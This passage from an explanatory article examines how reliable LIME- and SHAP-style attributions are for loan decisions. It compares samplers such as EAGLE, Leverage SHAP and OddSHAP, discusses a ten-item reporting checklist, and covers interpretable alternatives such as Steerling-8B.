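where $S$ is the number of inputs so far, $s^2$ is the weighted squared error of the fit, $\bar\pi$ is the average weight, and $W$ is the distance the user will accept between the estimate and either end of the 95 per cent interval. With $S = 200$, $s^2 = 0.01$ and $\bar\pi = 0.5$, a distance of 0.02 takes about 570 more inputs, and a distance of 0.01 takes about 2,870. For pictures of the digit 4, the number ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting that Slack and colleagues tried, and up to 20,000 at stricter ones. A default of, say, 1,000 samples would thus be wasteful for some pictures and far too small for others.

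To reduce the number of model runs, the team also proposed focused sampling, which prioritises altered inputs whose scores the current fit predicts with the least certainty. With focused sampling, explanations changed 53 per cent less on average when the input changed slightly. Only BayesSHAP on German Credit showed no significant improvement.

### What the interval leaves out

The "true" values in that test came from the same method with more samples, so the intervals account for sampling error but not for whether LIME's neighbourhood or SHAP's background data suits the question.

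The earlier example of a 30-point jump in risk at a debt of $20,000 shows how large the omission can be. Lines fitted to three ranges of debt had slopes of 0, 8.4 and 2.2. With enough samples, each slope would have a very narrow interval, and the three intervals would not overlap.

A second measure in BayesLIME helps a little. It estimates how badly a straight line fits the model's scores in the chosen neighbourhood, and the misfit does not vanish as the sample grows. For the two wider ranges, it would show the user that a slope is a poor description. In the narrow range, however, the line fits without error and the interval shrinks to zero, so the user sees no sign of the jump.

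This kind of error has no standard interval, because the choice of neighbourhood or background is not a random draw. A lender can compute the attribution under each choice it could justify and report the results side by side. If debt ranks first whether the background is all applicants or only accepted ones, that agreement is more useful to the reader than a third decimal place on either result.

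### Choosing more informative inputs

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, point out a flaw in focused sampling: it ignores how far a new input lies from the case to explain. Their method, EAGLE, looks for the altered input $z$ with the largest value of

$$\pi(z)\; z^{\top} V z.$$

The first factor is the closeness weight from LIME. The second is large when $z$ would test coefficients that are still uncertain, as recorded in the matrix $V$. EAGLE scores 1,000 candidates this way, runs the model on the ten with the highest scores, refits the regression and repeats.

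With 500 model runs per explanation, the average top-five overlap between repeated explanations was:

| Data | LIME | BayesLIME | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| German Credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Census income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Telescope signals | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Photographs | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

An overlap of 0.67 means two runs share four of their top five features. Other methods did better than EAGLE on COMPAS and on the photographs, but none did as well across all six datasets.

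EAGLE also needed 22 to 38 per cent fewer model runs than BayesLIME to reach the same D-efficiency, a measure of how far the uncertainty about the coefficients has shrunk. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because D-efficiency depends only on which inputs a method chose and how it weighted them, not on the black box's outputs. A high value therefore cannot show that the coefficients are right. The paper's accuracy guarantee also assumes that the model's scores are linear in the inputs plus random noise, and a real black box may not be linear even near the applicant.

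On COMPAS, an explanation with 500 model runs took EAGLE 8.2 seconds, BayesLIME 14.6 seconds and LIME 0.11 seconds. Chugh and colleagues call this "only a modest increase in computational cost", but EAGLE took 72 times as long as LIME. If LIME's running time kept growing at the same rate, it could score more than 40,000 altered inputs in those 8.2 seconds. For a fast model on a table of loans, using LIME with more altered inputs is probably the better way to reduce sampling error. EAGLE makes more sense when every run of the model is slow or costs money.

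### Better samples of feature subsets

KernelSHAP has a similar choice to make about which subsets of features to try. With ten features, its sampling weights would pick a subset of one feature 20 per cent of the time and a subset of five only 7 per cent of the time. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, replace these weights with leverage scores, a standard measure of how much each row matters to a regression. Computing them normally means going through every row, and here there is a row for almost every subset. Musco and Witter proved that the score of a subset $S$ of $n$ features is simply

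$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|S|}}.$$

Every size from one to nine then has the same 11 per cent chance of being sampled. The regression afterwards corrects for the new sampling rates, so it still estimates the same quantity.

With ten samples per feature, Leverage SHAP had an average squared error 29 to 92 per cent lower than the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard software on seven of eight datasets. The tests used boosted-tree models, whose exact Shapley values can be calculated. The eighth dataset has only four features, so both methods tried every subset and tied. The paper's headline figure, a 50 per cent cut in squared error, corresponds to a cut of about 29 per cent in the typical error in a bar's length. This improvement is worthwhile because it needs no extra samples, but it would not make the ranking reliable in a chart whose top bars are nearly equal.

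Both programs already use another trick, paired sampling. Whenever they draw a subset, they also draw its complement, the set of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why it works so well. A Shapley value depends only on the differences between subsets and their complements. In the original loan example, the full set and the empty set differ by 52 − 20 = 32, and debt alone differs from income and history by 32 − 28 = 4. The other two pairs that matter for debt differ by 50 − 22 = 28 and 34 − 26 = 8. Debt's Shapley value is

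$$\frac{32 + 4}{3} + \frac{28 + 8}{6} = 12 + 6 = 18.$$

If both members of a pair rose by ten points, no Shapley value would change, so there is no need to estimate the level of each pair.

Fumagalli and colleagues built OddSHAP on this result. It uses a quick tree model to estimate which combinations of features matter, then fits only the terms that affect the differences. With 10,000 samples, its squared error was 6 to 62 times lower than Leverage SHAP's in seven tests. The advantage was smaller with fewer samples, and for a language model that rates film reviews, it was less than a factor of two with 1,440 samples. Part of OddSHAP's running time also grows with the cube of the number of samples. *PolySHAP* (2026) also reports more accurate estimates than KernelSHAP, but its method fits many more terms, and Fumagalli and colleagues give no results for it in their tests with 60 features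 or more.

These samplers all take the background as given, as Musco and Witter state. None of them would have helped on Give Me Some Credit, where the changes between runs came only from the background rows. A lender should find out which source of error is larger before it changes its software. If the model consists of decision trees, interventional TreeSHAP eliminates the subset error.

### A ten-item checklist

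Even an accurate attribution is hard to interpret if nobody says how the software produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose that every study that relies on one should report ten things. For the four-feature example, the entries could look like this:

| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | neural network; probability of default for one applicant |
| 2. Features and display | four fields, with plus and minus signs, in percentage points |
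| 3. Baseline or reference | accepted applicants, 100 per run |
| 4. Value function | marginal |
| 5. Path or sampling of subsets | all 16 subsets |
| 6. Axioms | bars add up to the prediction minus the background average; unused fields get zero |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | five runs, with seeds; order of income and savings not settled |
| 8. Sanity check | different rankings from a copy with random weights |
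| 9. Faithfulness and stability | change in risk when each field changes; change in bars for similar applicants |
| 10. Known failure modes | income and savings are correlated, so some comparisons involve unlikely people |

The first five items specify the estimand and how the software approximates it, and take a few minutes to write down. They would have prevented many apparent contradictions between methods. Sarpong and Commey advise analysts who find a disagreement to check that both methods explain the same output and the same features, then compare their value functions and baselines, then measure each method's approximation error. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks should be counted as a real one.

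A report can still easily overstate its accuracy, as one of their own illustrations shows. The illustration describes TreeSHAP on a credit-risk model with 1,000 reference rows from the training data, and under "approximation" it lists the computation as exact, with no sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 rows. But if the question concerns the whole population of borrowers, the rows are themselves a sample, and another 1,000 would give slightly different attributions.

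The checklist also doesn't require lenders to check whether retraining the model would change the reasons, or to test the chart with the people who will read it. A lender could complete all ten items and still send letters that most applicants misunderstand.

The checklist appeared in July 2026, and it is too early to say much about whether people follow it. Sarpong and Commey offer it as a proposal, "not as a community-ratified standard". Some researchers already report much of what it asks for. Fumagalli and colleagues, for example, state their value function, number of background rows, sampling budget and number of predictions explained, and they publish their code. But people who design estimators have to report such details for their comparisons to make sense, so their habits are a poor guide to what a hospital or a bank reports.

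### Models built to be understood

Some critics think better checks are the wrong goal. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) summarises the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that post hoc explanations are unstable, often unfaithful, and no basis for holding anyone to account. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advised using a model that people can read in the first place.

Leonelli agrees with the criticism and goes further, calling the instability "not a correctable limitation of specific methods". The evidence on samplers contradicts this for instability between repeated runs, which more or better samples reduce. The claim is more plausible for changes caused by retraining, which more sampling can't remove. Leonelli also writes that LIME and SHAP explanations have no formal relationship to the model. But an exact marginal Shapley value does, because the model and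 the background data determine it completely. A better objection is that this relationship may not be the one the applicant asked about.

Defenders of post hoc methods argue that the methods help with debugging. Slack describes a classifier that tells birds from dogs in the laboratory but fails on new photographs. The explanations highlight the furniture, and the developers realise that they have built "a couch detector". The highlights can be useful here even if they are inaccurate, because they give the developers a hypothesis to test by photographing a bird on a couch. If the highlights are misleading, the developers lose an afternoon. Wang and colleagues gave similar advice to business researchers. An applicant who receives an explanation in a refusal letter cannot run such a test, so the explanation deserves less trust there than when developers use it for debugging.

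Rudin's advice is easiest for lenders to follow because their data are a table with a modest number of columns. How much accuracy they lose by following it depends on the dataset. In Balfaqih and Arief's freight study, the linear model's average accuracy was within four percentage points of the other models'. A four-point gap could mean thousands of extra mistakes for a large bank, but a readable model might lose no accuracy on the bank's own data. The bank can check by training a readable model and a black box and comparing them on loans it has kept aside, although it will know the outcomes only for applicants it accepted.

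The advice is harder to apply to language models. As Leonelli puts it, "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". Leonelli proposes letting a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that connect them, make the decision instead. Experts would draw up the network in advance, and the language model would only read the application and put the result into words. The proposal is conceptual, and Leonelli treats the step from text to variables as unsolved. If the language model misread an applicant's income, the decision could be wrong even if the network's calculations were correct.

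Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built interpretability into the language model instead. Their team at Guide Labs labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, has a layer that represents these concepts, and its score for each possible output token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder. The team also hid tokens at random during training, so the model learned to handle missing input. This addresses a problem with SHAP and LIME, whose artificial inputs may be unlike anything the model has seen.

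The concept layer seems to reduce performance moderately. In experiments with and without the layer, it made models slightly worse, and the loss did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Because of this difference in training, the comparison does not isolate the effect of making a model interpretable, and the smaller experiments are better evidence of it.

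The exact sum shows how much the item labelled "legal language" contributed, but not that the label is right, and the remainder is unlabelled. Madsen and colleagues report that larger models predict the labelled concepts better and send more of each prediction through them. These measurements of the model do not show whether a reader would notice a wrong answer.

People can overtrust readable models too, as the apartment experiments and Kaur and colleagues' sessions with data scientists showed. The choice of comparison group also still matters with a readable model. Under the simple scorecard described earlier, the main reason for refusal was different for each comparison group. With such a scorecard, a lender could skip the repeated runs, but it would still have to say whom it compared the applicant with and test whether its loan officers catch the scorecard's mistakes.
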